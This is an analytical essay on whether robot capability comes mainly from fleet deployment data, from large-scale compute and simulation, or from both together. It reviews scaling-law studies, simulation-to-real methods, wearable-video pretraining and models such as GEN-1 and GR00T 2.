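Much of the web is junk, so developers began to filter their training data. Cleaning cut one well-known crawl from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Developers also paid educated people to write expert examples, and this labour became the bottleneck. By then, a more basic flaw in training by imitation had appeared. When a model lacks the answer, a confident guess gets a lower loss than an admission of ignorance, because the guess is closer in form to the right answer. Chat models then based later answers on their own earlier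 mistakes.

Vedder says reinforcement learning mostly fixed this. The model works through a problem and receives a score for its answer, so a model that asserts falsehoods and cannot recover from them scores badly. He says most training compute now goes into this kind of practice.

Robotics is at an earlier stage and has no equivalent of the web. Laboratories buy recordings and train robots to imitate them. People then correct the robot's mistakes, and the laboratories train it on those corrections, a method called DAgger. Standard Bots does much the same when its staff rescue a stuck arm. Vedder thinks it is untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable enough.

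He has "a high degree of confidence" in a different method, called real-to-sim-to-real. A developer builds a simulation from a real scene, trains the policy in it by reinforcement learning, and then runs the policy on the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated worlds, which the company hopes will reduce costly experiments on hardware. World Labs is not a neutral source, because it had just acquired the start-up that built the system. The method is attractive because, as *Fifty Failures a Day* paraphrases Nvidia's Jim Fan, a developer can train ten thousand simulated robots in parallel and treat the real world as the ten-thousand-and-first.

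Frontier models may also reduce the work of building simulations. In *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, O'Shei (2026) discusses research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and their collaborators, who had coding agents set up simulated environments and write the reward functions without human demonstrations. This would partly answer Beard's complaint that many tasks are hard to reduce to a score, and it would replace another kind of human labour with compute.

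Reinforcement learning worked on language models after pretraining, the long first stage on web text, had already given them broad knowledge. Vedder expects robot models to need large-scale imitation first too, but he says they lack the supply of novel data that made it work for text, which leaves a gap in the comparison. Jang's answer would be cameras that people wear, but these have to keep recording new things.

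### Why deploying first may not supply novelty

Vedder had earlier objected to deploying robots first and learning from their work. *Moneyball for Physical AI* (Garg, 2026) summarises his reasoning: the customers willing to pay for an immature robot are the ones whose workplaces vary very little. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* makes a similar argument. Customers need a high success rate, which is easiest to reach by constraining the task, but a tightly constrained task provides little that helps with the next one. The strategy is therefore circular, because a robot must already handle variety before it can work in the places where it would learn to.

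Garg compares deployment data to an oil well that produces less and less, and models their value after n logged attempts as

U(n) = U₀ + ΔU(1 − e^(−n/n_c))

U₀ is the starting value, ΔU is the most the job can add, and n_c sets how quickly the robot exhausts the job's variety. After n_c attempts the developer has 63 per cent of the possible gain, and after three times as many, 95 per cent. If n_c is 10,000 for a packing job, one robot that packs 1,000 items a day reaches 95 per cent in a month. A thousand robots that share their data reach it after packing 30 items each, and can then pack for years without adding much. The formula is a model rather than a measurement, and n_c could be much larger for messy work.

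A company with customers as varied as Beard's can move to a new job when the old one yields less new data, but Garg argues that each new job brings new engineering costs. The objection is weaker for homes. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* accepts that homes keep supplying new situations, which is also why Børnich chose them.

### One model that reasons and acts

Until recently, large language models planned a robot's task and left the movements to a smaller model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released on 3 September 2026, can specify the gripper positions itself. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) quotes Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, who thinks it "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and action. Some people in the industry expect this to ruin specialist companies. In *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*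 (Xu, 2026), Zhu Zheng, co-founder of a Chinese company that works on models for robots, said that language-model companies might well swallow firms like his, and that these firms had only one or two years to respond.

Most researchers are probably more cautious. Xu describes a survey of over 100 people at IROS, a major robotics conference. About a third thought that robotics research was finished, while the largest group saw large models as tools. The poll was informal and Xu reports it second-hand, so it shows little more than that opinion is divided.

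The most prominent convert to this view is Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that in August 2026 he still stressed how badly humanoids adapt to unfamiliar tasks. He thought the industry's turning point would come when a robot could do 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar places on spoken instructions alone. He expected this to take two to three years at best and five or ten at worst, according to 中华网's *王兴兴:犯的最大错误是还不够相信AI GPT-6加速身智能到来* (2026).

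Then Unitree connected Astra to its robots. In a speech recounted in DoNews' *王兴兴：尽可能相信AI，我真的很害怕浪费每一天*, Wang said the model controlled a robot as it painted, without any extra training, and that it changed colours and washed the brush although nobody had programmed those steps. On 12 October he told an industry fair that his biggest mistake in over a decade had been believing too little in AI, and that the turning point might be one or two years away. He added that robots still had to become more general and more efficient before mass use (Hu, 2026, *宇树科技王兴兴：过去犯的最大错误是对AI还不够相信*).

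Wang's change of mind is interesting because Unitree makes many robots, and he credited the advance to another company's model rather than to data from Unitree's robots. But he also gains if this view is right. If anyone can buy a model that controls robots, a company that mainly sells robot bodies can sell more of them without training its own model.

### Speed, contact and Astra's training data

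Large models are slow and expensive to run. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to fit on a robot. Shen said a robot would probably still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. Xu reports that the entrepreneur Chen Boyuan found Astra might take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup. These problems already existed in 2023, when the largest and most capable version of Google's RT-2 ran on four chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second.

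These are serious objections to having a frontier model run a robot directly, but they don't show that general ability comes from something other than frontier training. A developer could use the large model to train a small, fast one, as Standard Bots does with its own base model. How much general ability the small model would keep is a separate question.

The trouble with simulation goes deeper. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the gap between simulation and reality by writing the next state of each as

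x_sim(t+1) = f_sim(x(t), u(t), e)

x_real(t+1) = f_real(x(t), u(t))

where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, u is the command and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as mass. Reinforcement learning finds whatever earns reward under f_sim, including behaviour that works only because f_sim is wrong. A small error often does no harm in walking. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the robotics company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and moved the model to a real robot, which walked "with no tweaks or changes". But Lee, like Beard, thinks the strategy works less well for many other tasks. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, slightly wrong friction can decide whether the plug slides in or jams. O'Shei adds the play in a real robot's gears and the noise in its sensors, and concludes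 that developers still have to test on hardware.

Building the simulation from a real scene should narrow the gap, but cameras miss friction here too, and Levine's objection to surrogate data still applies. Nomagic, a warehouse-robot company, goes further, arguing that nobody can predict the unusual cases that make robots fail, so any solution has to come from robots at work. Nomagic sells such robots, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Its argument is more about reliability than breadth, but simulation is supposed to provide reliability too.

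Astra is ambiguous evidence because people disagree about why it can control robots. Vedder says that OpenAI pretrained it on first-person human video and teleoperated robot data. Xu reports two other explanations, one that OpenAI paid people to make and label 3D data, and the other that the ability transferred from reinforcement learning on code. If code is responsible, Astra is a strong example of transfer from large-scale training to physical work. If Vedder is right, it shows only that robot data collected for training are useful in a frontier training run. None of the three explanations involves operational data.

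### What would refute the view

A fleet operator would refute this case most clearly by using a small fraction of a frontier developer's total compute to build a model that matched frontier models at programming, science and unfamiliar robot tasks.

Simulation offers a narrower test of Vedder's prediction, which would look wrong if robots still failed at plugs and cables after a hundred times more simulated practice, but a few weeks of real work fixed the problem. In Jang's version, a new robot or task will need less and less data of its own as broad training grows. If each one still needs thousands of hours, the broad training is not transferring as he expects.

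The view would also be weaker if new frontier models kept improving at everything except robot control, and improved at that only after their developers added large amounts of operational data. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened, since they cannot yet agree on what went into Astra.

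## The case that data and compute each supply what the other lacks

A third group of roboticists accepts part of each argument. They expect large-scale training to give a robot breadth, so that it can at least attempt an unfamiliar task, and recordings from a particular job to make it reliable at that job. Data and compute would then be what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. If so, a company with a fleet but no broad model has recordings that are useful mainly for the jobs they came from, and a laboratory with a broad model but no fleet has a robot that nearly works. Neither can make up for what it lacks with more of what it has, though each may be able to buy the missing input.

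Skild AI, a robot-software company, gives the clearest statement of this view in *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* (September 2026). Some people think deployment will become the ultimate source of training data for robots, while others think its data are too narrow to improve a general model. Skild calls both views "partly right". It plans to deploy copies of a general model in many different jobs and use recordings from each job to help specialise that copy. It would then train the general model on recordings from all the jobs, so that the next customer starts from a better model. Another thousand recordings of the same bottle being opened add little for a robot that can already open it reliably, but they might still help a general model that has to learn many tasks.

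Skild had more than 60 paying customers ten months after its first commercial deployment, so it knows the problem well and also has a product to sell. It gives no figures for how much the general model improves. Physical Intelligence has published a figure from its partner Weave, which makes home robots. Adding Weave's recordings to the pretraining data halved human interventions. However, that gain went to the company that supplied the data, whereas Skild's loop needs one customer's recordings to help the others.

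Reliability takes far longer than a first success. Skild's model needed a week to cook its first egg, then two months to do it dependably with different eggs and set-ups. The data for reliability need not come from paid work, however. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes a model that was pretrained without robot data and then learned each task from about an hour of robot recordings. The company collected those recordings for training, so GEN-1 supports broad training followed by task data but doesn't show that a fleet is needed.

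### Why a reliable robot sees little that is new

In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, published in July 2026, the roboticist Chris Paxton estimates that a robot has to succeed between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the time to be useful in most real jobs. The easiest way to reach that rate is to constrain the task, such as by always presenting the same part in the same position, so he expects the recordings from deployed robots to show little variety.

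Progress within one job is also slow, partly because failures become rarer as the robot improves. A Xiaomi robot that fits self-tapping nuts took about four months to raise its success rate from 90.2 per cent to 98 per cent. Paxton adds that rescuing a robot is an inefficient way to collect demonstrations, because the rescuer never fully explores what went wrong.

Some jobs may not need operational data. Paxton's example is a plug-insertion task from Sanctuary AI, so constrained that developers can cover nearly everything the robot will meet before they install it. If many factory jobs are like this, a fleet is not essential even for reliability, the one thing the complement view expects it to provide. But Nomagic claims that nobody can predict the unusual cases. Who is right probably depends on the job, since a plug held in a fixture varies much less than the stock of a warehouse.

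### What the number of possible states shows

Paxton also counts the situations that a robot could face. He describes a two-armed robot on a moving base with 18 numbers: three for where it stands and which way it faces, one for the height of its torso, six for the position and orientation of each hand, and one for how far each gripper is open. Every object nearby adds another six. If each number can take ten values, then with N objects there are

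10^(18 + 6N)

possible states. That makes 10²⁴ with one object, 10⁴⁸ with five and 10⁷⁸ with ten, which is close to the number of atoms in the known universe.

No fleet can learn by visiting all of these states. A million robots that each recorded 30 states a second, day and night, without repeating any, would need about a billion years to record the states with a single object.

The count is much less useful for estimating how many examples a robot needs. Most of the states are useless because they leave objects hanging in mid-air or overlapping, and Paxton himself says the useful regions are relatively limited. He worries that developers will miss some small region that turns out to matter.

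A similar count would have made language look impossible to learn. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told 80,000 Hours that English speakers typically use about 20,000 words, and that the number of possible sentences is vast but much smaller than the number of possible motions. But 20,000 words can form about 10⁸⁶ strings of 20 words, more than Paxton's total for ten objects. Language models still learned to write well from tens of trillions of tokens, a little over 10¹³.

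So a developer needs to know how well a model copes with states it has not seen. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) varied factors such as the table's texture, the background and the distracting objects in view, and found that most pairs of changes were no harder for a robot to handle than either change alone. Where this holds, developers can cover each factor separately instead of every combination. For one object, ten values of each of 24 numbers would then take 240 examples instead of 10²⁴. This probably works less well for contact, because whether a plug jams depends on the exact positions of the plug and the socket together, whereas a table's texture and its background hardly affect each other.

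### Driving, homes and many fleets

Paxton makes exceptions for work that keeps producing new situations. Driving is a single task, but it is so valuable that a company can keep collecting data on it almost indefinitely, though he thinks data alone have not been enough even there so far. The other exception is homes, where companies such as Weave and 1X can have a person take over remotely when a robot gets stuck. He still calls this an "excruciating" way to collect the right data. Other companies could employ a team to invent new tasks for their robots, but that would be a return to purpose-collected data.

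In an earlier essay, *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, he predicted that data would eventually solve robotics, which he called a dramatic shift from his old preference for planning and separate modules. By 2026 he expected the number of robots to make up for the weakness of each fleet's data, as long as the robots do interesting things and others can use the recordings.

The second condition may be harder to meet than the first. If Beard is right that a fleet's data give its owner a growing lead, the owner has a strong reason not to share them. A supplier like Skild, whose model runs on many customers' robots, could perhaps pool the data without any customer giving them directly to a rival.

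### How to get the first robots to work

Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to the newsletter Understanding AI. A robot has to do useful work before it can record any, but it needs data to become useful. Robots still face this problem in many kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) found that companies already use robots commercially to deliver food, move goods around warehouses and inspect infrastructure, but not yet for most industrial and household tasks.

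Companies therefore need a way to get data at scale before they deploy, and the first to find one could have a big advantage. Pathak is betting on simulation. He argues that a model trained to adapt to enough different simulated surroundings and robot bodies will adapt to real ones too. Skild pretrains on simulation and human video, then adds teleoperation, according to A3, an automation trade association.

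A project at the Allen Institute for AI took a similar approach, generating 5,704 hours of simulated robot motion in 94,200 environments. A model trained on this data could control a real robot well enough to put an apple on a plate, but the project did not include tasks involving cloth, rope or plug insertion. Most of the experts who spoke to Understanding AI did not share Pathak's optimism about simulation.

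On Pathak's account, large-scale training has to come before operational data. A company with robots but little compute would need someone else's model to start the loop.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, proposes a way to start without a large dataset. He agrees with Sutton that general methods will win eventually, but doubts that the public or investors will wait for the necessary data, which he thinks could take 100,000 years to gather at current rates. He argues that engineers should first get robots working with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", in which separate modules, based on geometry and physics, handle tasks such as planning a path or controlling a motor. Engineers can test and replace each module on its own. Combined with some learning, this approach can make a robot reliable enough to sell. The robot then records data as it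 works, and its maker uses the data to improve it and teach it adjacent skills. Goldberg would start with jobs such as parcel sorting, where the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay mostly the same.

Other roboticists have reached a similar compromise. In a May 2025 debate, moderated by Goldberg, on whether data will solve robotics, Russ Tedrake of MIT argued that data-driven methods are critical. He later said that the field would probably need "both data and models", according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. These models were mathematical descriptions of the physical world, so Tedrake was combining data with engineering knowledge rather than with compute.

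Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, one of his two main examples (the other is the robotaxi company Waymo). Ambi trained its parcel-sorting robots largely in simulation, put more than 80 machines to work, and had collected over 200,000 hours of operational data by January 2025. It thus got past the chicken-and-egg problem without a frontier training run. In *PRIME-1*, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg found that a model's error in judging depth was 23 per cent higher when they pretrained it on public datasets instead of Ambi's own images. But they had used only about a tenth of their data, and named cost and compute as the current limits.

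Ambi moved from sorting parcels to the adjacent skill of stacking them. Goldberg calls the two tasks very different, and for an engineer they probably are, but both involve similar parcels in similar buildings. Paxton has much larger steps than this in mind when he doubts that one task helps with the next.

Frontier models can now do some of the conventional engineering. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which Goldberg co-wrote, studies "variational automation", jobs in which the robot and workspace stay fixed but objects vary in shape and position. Coding agents built on tools such as Claude and Gemini assembled a control program from a library of 51 skills and refined it in simulation. The finished program runs on the robot without the agents.

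Ambi has also used agents to study its operational data. Lorica (2026) reports in *I changed my mind about world models* that the agents analysed 500 events from Ambi's warehouses and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. Ambi tried all three on customers' robots for ten days. Two slowed the work, but the third added 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi put it on 30 per cent of its US fleet.

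This is a very direct example of data and compute complementing each other. The recordings showed where the robots were losing time, and agents whose general ability came from training elsewhere suggested what to change. So Goldberg's proposal now benefits from frontier compute, though it had seemed to offer a way around that compute.

### Where the three positions disagree

Whether a fleet can collect enough data depends on how fast a robot's skill grows with data. If its failure rate is proportional to 1/D^b, where D is the amount of data and b is a constant, going from one failure in ten to one in a thousand would take 100 times as much data if b were 1, and 10,000 times as much if b were 0.5. A fleet might collect 100 times as much within a few years but would struggle to collect 10,000 times as much. Vedder expects developers to get this reliability from simulated practice instead, while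 on the complement view, they will need real data from the job.

The formula treats every hour of data as equally informative, which none of the three sides believes. Beard and Børnich expect the right customers to keep supplying variety, but Paxton mostly doubts it. Skild holds that a recording can be useless to a specialist and still useful to a generalist. A fleet owner could test this by training one copy of a general model on the first month of a robot's recordings and another on the twelfth month, then comparing them on jobs the robot has never done.

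People also disagree about the direction of transfer. The argument for putting compute first depends on training on text, code and video carrying over to physical work, while Børnich's argument depends on training on physical work carrying over to other tasks. Levine suggested on The Peterman Pod in autumn 2026 that a robot model may absorb knowledge from other sources better once it has gained a basic understanding of the physical world from real robot data. If this effect is large, robot data would add breadth as well as reliability, and the complement view would be wrong to credit it with reliability alone.

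Even data that are informative and transfer well may be too scarce. Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at the robot maker AgiBot, says that the model sets the starting point and data determine the final result. He guesses that the industry may need about 100 million hours of data before robots can follow open-ended instructions out of the box (董, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*). That is about 400 times Ambi's total, which SiliconANGLE (2026) puts at over 250,000 production hours. The data would also have to cover far more than parcels. Yao expects robots at that stage to succeed at common tasks only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, below the 97 per cent that Paxton considers the minimum for most real work.

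## How robot skill grows with more data

The value of a fleet depends partly on the exponent b, which sets how quickly failures fall as recordings accumulate. Since 2024 several teams have tried to measure b by training the same model on different amounts of data. Most find something close to a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. None reports using recordings from robots at paid work, so results from this purpose-collected data apply to such recordings only by inference.

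Many later studies build on *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, which Lin, Hu and colleagues published in 2024. People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers, and the team ran over 15,000 trials on real robots with objects and places that were not in the training data. Performance followed a rough power law in the number of environments and the number of objects, but not in the number of demonstrations. Once each environment had a moderate number of demonstrations, adding more hardly helped. A packing line adds thousands of demonstrations a day but no new environments, so most of its data is the kind that hardly improved performance in this study.

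### Pretraining on thousands of hours

Lin's team trained a separate policy for each task. In four larger studies, researchers instead pretrained a robot foundation model on many tasks, varied the amount of pretraining data, and measured the model's performance after further training.

Shi, Chen and colleagues used AgiBot's own dataset in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), which Yao Maoqing of AgiBot co-wrote. Wu, Lu and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026). The electronics company Xiaomi describes its model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). The largest dataset is in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025).

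| Study | Who recorded the pretraining data | Amount compared | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Teleoperators using one type of robot | None to 1 million demonstrations | Average score on four tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.58 |
| Wu and colleagues | Teleoperators using nine types of robot | 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Success on 25 tasks rose throughout |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | People with handheld grippers | None to 20,000 hours | Success on four tasks rose from 26% to 75% |
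| Generalist | People with wearable devices | Parts of a 270,000-hour dataset | Success rose with pretraining data in blind comparisons |

All four curves were still rising at the largest amount of data, but the gains got smaller. Xiaomi's first 2,500 hours raised success by 27 percentage points, while the last 10,000 hours added only 6. The robots tidied and packed unfamiliar objects in rooms they had not seen, but the four tasks were in the training data.

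The scores in the AgiBot study give partial credit, and a score of 1 means that the robot completed every step perfectly. Shi and colleagues fitted the gap between the robot's score and 1 as

gap = 1.24 × D^(−0.08)

where D is the number of demonstrations. With an exponent that small, halving the gap takes about 5,800 times as much data. This may be too pessimistic, because the fit includes the model without pretraining, using its fine-tuning data as the value of D. Among the models that did have pretraining, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.42 as the data grew tenfold, which implies that halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. Both estimates assume that the amount of fine-tuning data stays the same, and more of that would help too.

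A robot's success rate can also rise with more data and still be far below 97 per cent, Paxton's minimum for useful work. After fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations of each task, the best version of LingBot-VLA completed about 17 per cent of its attempts on the full set of 100 tasks and made about 35 per cent of the possible progress. The tests were hard, and it beat the rival models, including a successor to π0 that completed 13 per cent.

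Generalist gives its power law as

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the model's prediction error on a task after fine-tuning, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for that task. The company uses the formula to work out how much task data it could save by adding more pretraining data. More pretraining clearly helped when the model had only 5.6 hours of recordings for a task. The best results, with success as high as 99 per cent in some cases, needed the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task data.

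Generalist AI has since released two successors to GEN-0. GEN-1, released in April 2026, trained on over half a million hours of data. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), the average success rate was 19 per cent without pretraining, 64 per cent with GEN-0 and 99 per cent with GEN-1. The rise from 64 to 99 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data, because the company also used more compute, improved its algorithms and let the robots learn from their own attempts.

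Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* followed in August. The model had been pretraining for over eight months and its prediction error was still falling, though its developers changed the architecture along the way. They tested it on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and zips. Given one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and no further training, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data for each task, it reached 83 per cent. This roughly fits Jang's view that each new task needs less data of its own as the broad training grows, but 83 per cent is still far below the reliability that a factory would pay for.

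Generalist's GEN-0 announcement lists both robots and wearable devices as data sources, but the company later wrote that the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 trained on no robot data. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the devices as wearable pincers that record small movements and images while people do manual tasks. The recordings come from homes, warehouses and factories, so some of the wearers may have been doing their normal jobs. But people made the recordings to train a model, and no robot was doing the work.

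### Why more data needs a larger model

Generalist found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. The company calls this plateau ossification, a term from research on language models, where it had appeared in much smaller models. So if a company can only afford to train small models, the extra data from a larger fleet would at some point stop improving them.

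Xiaomi's experiments allow a rough comparison between adding data and adding parameters. Its model with 5.1 billion parameters, pretrained on about 10,000 hours of recordings, succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A model half that size, pretrained on 20,000 hours, succeeded 61 per cent of the time. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training the two models took about the same compute if each went through its recordings the same number of times. At this scale, then, using compute for a larger model raised the success rate more than using it for more data. This is only one comparison on four tasks, and doubling the size again, to 10.5 billion parameters, added 4 percentage points.

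Xiaomi had collected over 100,000 hours of data, but it ran its scaling experiments on about 20,000 hours because its compute budget was limited.

Robot performance can also improve with compute when the stock of recordings stays the same. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, worked with 23 public datasets containing 6,692 hours of recorded actions, some of them simulated. They trained a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. The robot plans by searching for a series of movements whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The team varied the model from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and found that its error followed

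L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The γ term lets the exponent change as compute grows, so the curve can bend in a way that an ordinary power law can't.

Planning improved along with prediction. In simulated kitchens, only models trained with more than 10²² FLOP could solve the tasks that involved moving objects. Smaller models often dropped objects by accidentally opening the gripper, whereas those with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed.

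### Lower error and completed tasks

Many of these curves plot prediction error rather than task success. To measure prediction error, a developer sets aside some recordings, shows the model what the robot or person saw, and calculates how far the model's predicted movement is from the actual one. This gives a precise number within minutes, whereas counting completed tasks requires a robot, many attempts, and a person to reset the scene.

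A low prediction error does not guarantee that the robot will succeed. If half the demonstrators push a block from the left and half from the right, a model that predicts the average may have a fairly low error and still send the robot straight into the block. Prediction error also weights every moment equally, though a millimetre matters much more when inserting a plug than when moving the arm across a table. And it misses compounding errors, because each prediction starts from a recorded situation rather than from wherever the robot's earlier mistakes would have left it.

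Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, found that error did not always track success reliably, and they report that Lin's team had found the same. They therefore counted successes instead. Other studies measured both and found that models with lower error succeeded more often. Xiaomi's pretrained models that had lower error on held-out recordings also completed more tasks on real robots after further training. Generalist confirmed its trend in blind comparisons between models on real robots. Zholus and colleagues found, over more than 50,000 test episodes, that their world model's error correlated strongly with its success at planning.

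Even when the two measures agree on whether a change helps, they can differ on what helps most. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* concludes from prediction error that data mattered more than model size and were the main bottleneck. But when measured by completed tasks, doubling the smallest model added 14 points, while doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6. A company that looked only at prediction error could easily make the wrong choice between buying robots and buying chips.

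### What precision costs

Factories often need a robot to do one task very precisely rather than many tasks fairly well. Xu and colleagues studied this in simulation with three tasks: putting a peg in a hole, stacking slender blocks and rolling a ball to a target. In over 100 training runs, they varied how much precision each task required and how many demonstrations the policy trained on. The demonstrations came from scripts that knew every object's true position or, for the ball, from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so none of the data came from people or working robots.

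For a fixed level of precision, the failure rate followed a power law whose exponent depended heavily on how tight the fit was. The table gives the measured values of b for the peg, and what each implies for a robot that must cut its failure rate from one in ten to one in a thousand.

| Gap between peg and hole | b | Increase in data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 600 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 2,800 times |
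| 6 mm | 0.49 | 12,000 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 520,000 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 34 billion times |

The last column extends the fitted lines far beyond the experiments, so the larger figures show little more than that this method would not work. Stacking scaled worse, with an exponent of only 0.26 even in its easiest version. If real tasks behave like this, more demonstrations alone could make a robot reliable at loose-fitting work but not at precise assembly.

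The team's main result concerns the number of demonstrations, N, needed to reach a fixed success rate at precision P, measured here as the gap in millimetres:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the success rate. The constant c is the tightest gap the system can approach, which was 2.35 mm for the peg. As P gets close to c, m/(P − c) grows without limit, and N grows even faster. To succeed half the time, the formula requires about eight times as many demonstrations at 5 mm as at 10 mm, and about seven times as many at 4 mm as at 5 mm. The second increase is very uncertain, because the team's separate fits for 5 mm and 4 mm imply that the number only about doubles.

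Better equipment and better demonstrations lowered c, which more data could not do. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. It fell to 1.27 mm when the team replaced a demonstrator that realigned the peg twice before inserting it with one that pushed it straight in. The second demonstrator failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the team kept only its successes, which were easier to learn from because similar images always led to similar movements. This is mildly encouraging for operational data, because even a robot that fails often can produce good demonstrations if its owner can pick out the clean ones.

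The ball task is another reason to doubt that data can replace model size. With a small network, adding demonstrations barely improved success, and a clear power law appeared only after the team enlarged the network.

The precision law has been tested fairly narrowly. Each point comes from a single training run, the team extrapolated some values of N, and nobody has yet checked these fits on physical robots. The law also covers only imitation learning, and robots that learn from their own attempts may follow a different curve. Still, it suggests that collecting more data may not make a robot precise enough. If the cameras or the demonstrations limit precision, a thousand more robots with the same equipment would have the same limit.

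### Which kinds of variety help

Some kinds of variety help robots much more than others. Shi and colleagues tested this with three samples from AgiBot's dataset, each containing a tenth of the demonstrations:

| Pretraining sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.28 |
| All demonstrations from a tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| The tenth of tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the demonstrations of every task | 0.46 |

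The sample spread over every task gave the best results, even though it contained fewer demonstrations of the tested skills. Variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills when the robot faced new objects and surroundings.

This is probably the most useful result for judging operational data. A fleet in a few similar warehouses most resembles the sample from a tenth of the scenes, which was only slightly better than no pretraining. The same number of demonstrations spread widely improved the score more than three times as much. The comparison is imperfect because AgiBot's scenes included different tasks and a real warehouse would supply many more demonstrations. But Lin's results suggest that extra demonstrations in the same places would not make up the difference.

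Pretraining data need not come from many types of robot. Shi and colleagues compared a model pretrained on AgiBot's single type of robot with one pretrained on a public collection from 22 types, including the arm used in the test. With 125 new demonstrations for each simulated task, the model pretrained on many types did slightly better. With 250 the two were equal, and with more the AgiBot model did better. The AgiBot model also scored higher, 0.43 to 0.38, on a real robot that was new to it. The two datasets also differ in quality, so this does not prove that using one type is better. Even so, the results make Beard's estimate that data from a different robot are worth 100 to 1,000 times less look too pessimistic for a model that gets some training on the new robot.

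Recordings from the robot that a model will control can still help a great deal. One of the rival models that Wu and colleagues tested completed 14 per cent of attempts on a robot that featured heavily in its pretraining data, and between 3 and 6 per cent on the other three robots.

Differences between demonstrators were harmful. If one person folds a cloth quickly and another slowly, the same image is followed by different amounts of movement, and the model has no basis for choosing which to copy. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the usual speed in each situation, then rescaled the demonstrations to match. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. Recordings from a robot fleet could have the same problem if the fleet depends on many remote operators to rescue its robots.

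Generalist compared eight datasets from its data-collection partners and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Its published figures suggest that the effect can be small, at least on prediction error, where the best and worst datasets differed by less than 5 per cent. In data from the same partner, recordings of free-form activity gave errors at most about 1 per cent lower than recordings of specific tasks.

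### Filming people instead of running robots

If variety of scenes matters most, a head-mounted camera is a cheap way to get it. The wearer can record in a kitchen, a workshop or a laboratory without anyone installing a robot there. But the video contains no robot actions, so developers have to estimate the wearer's hand movements or find another way to use the images.

NVIDIA, which makes the chips that train most AI models, has gone furthest in testing this. Its EgoScale study used 20,854 hours of first-person video with estimated hand movements. Prediction error fell by a steady amount with each doubling of the video, and models with lower error performed better on a real robot hand. NVIDIA (2026) then released GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoids trained on more than 20,000 hours of such video, and called the relation between video and error the first scaling law for dexterity.

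GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, uses about twenty times as much. Huxiu reports that the model's pretraining data consisted of 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. The model predicts future images and the robot's movements together, so it can learn from a video how objects respond to being pushed or lifted, even without a record of the action. In a controlled comparison, more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50 to 70 per cent. Progress counts partly finished attempts, so the share of completed tasks would be lower.

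NVIDIA also tested 50 tasks that the target robot had never done. The model succeeded 40 per cent of the time with no demonstrations, and 95 per cent with five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes to record. In a chemistry task, a robot learned to line a funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and succeeded 65 per cent of the time. All the demonstrations of this task came from humans, but the robot still needed some general movement data from its own body.

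These results weaken Beard's argument that video teaches too little about force and friction to be of much use. They count less clearly against Levine's argument, because he accepts human video as a supplement and GR00T 2 also relies on a substantial amount of real robot data. He also expects more capable models to gain less from such substitutes for robot data, but so far the benefit has continued to grow at a very large scale.

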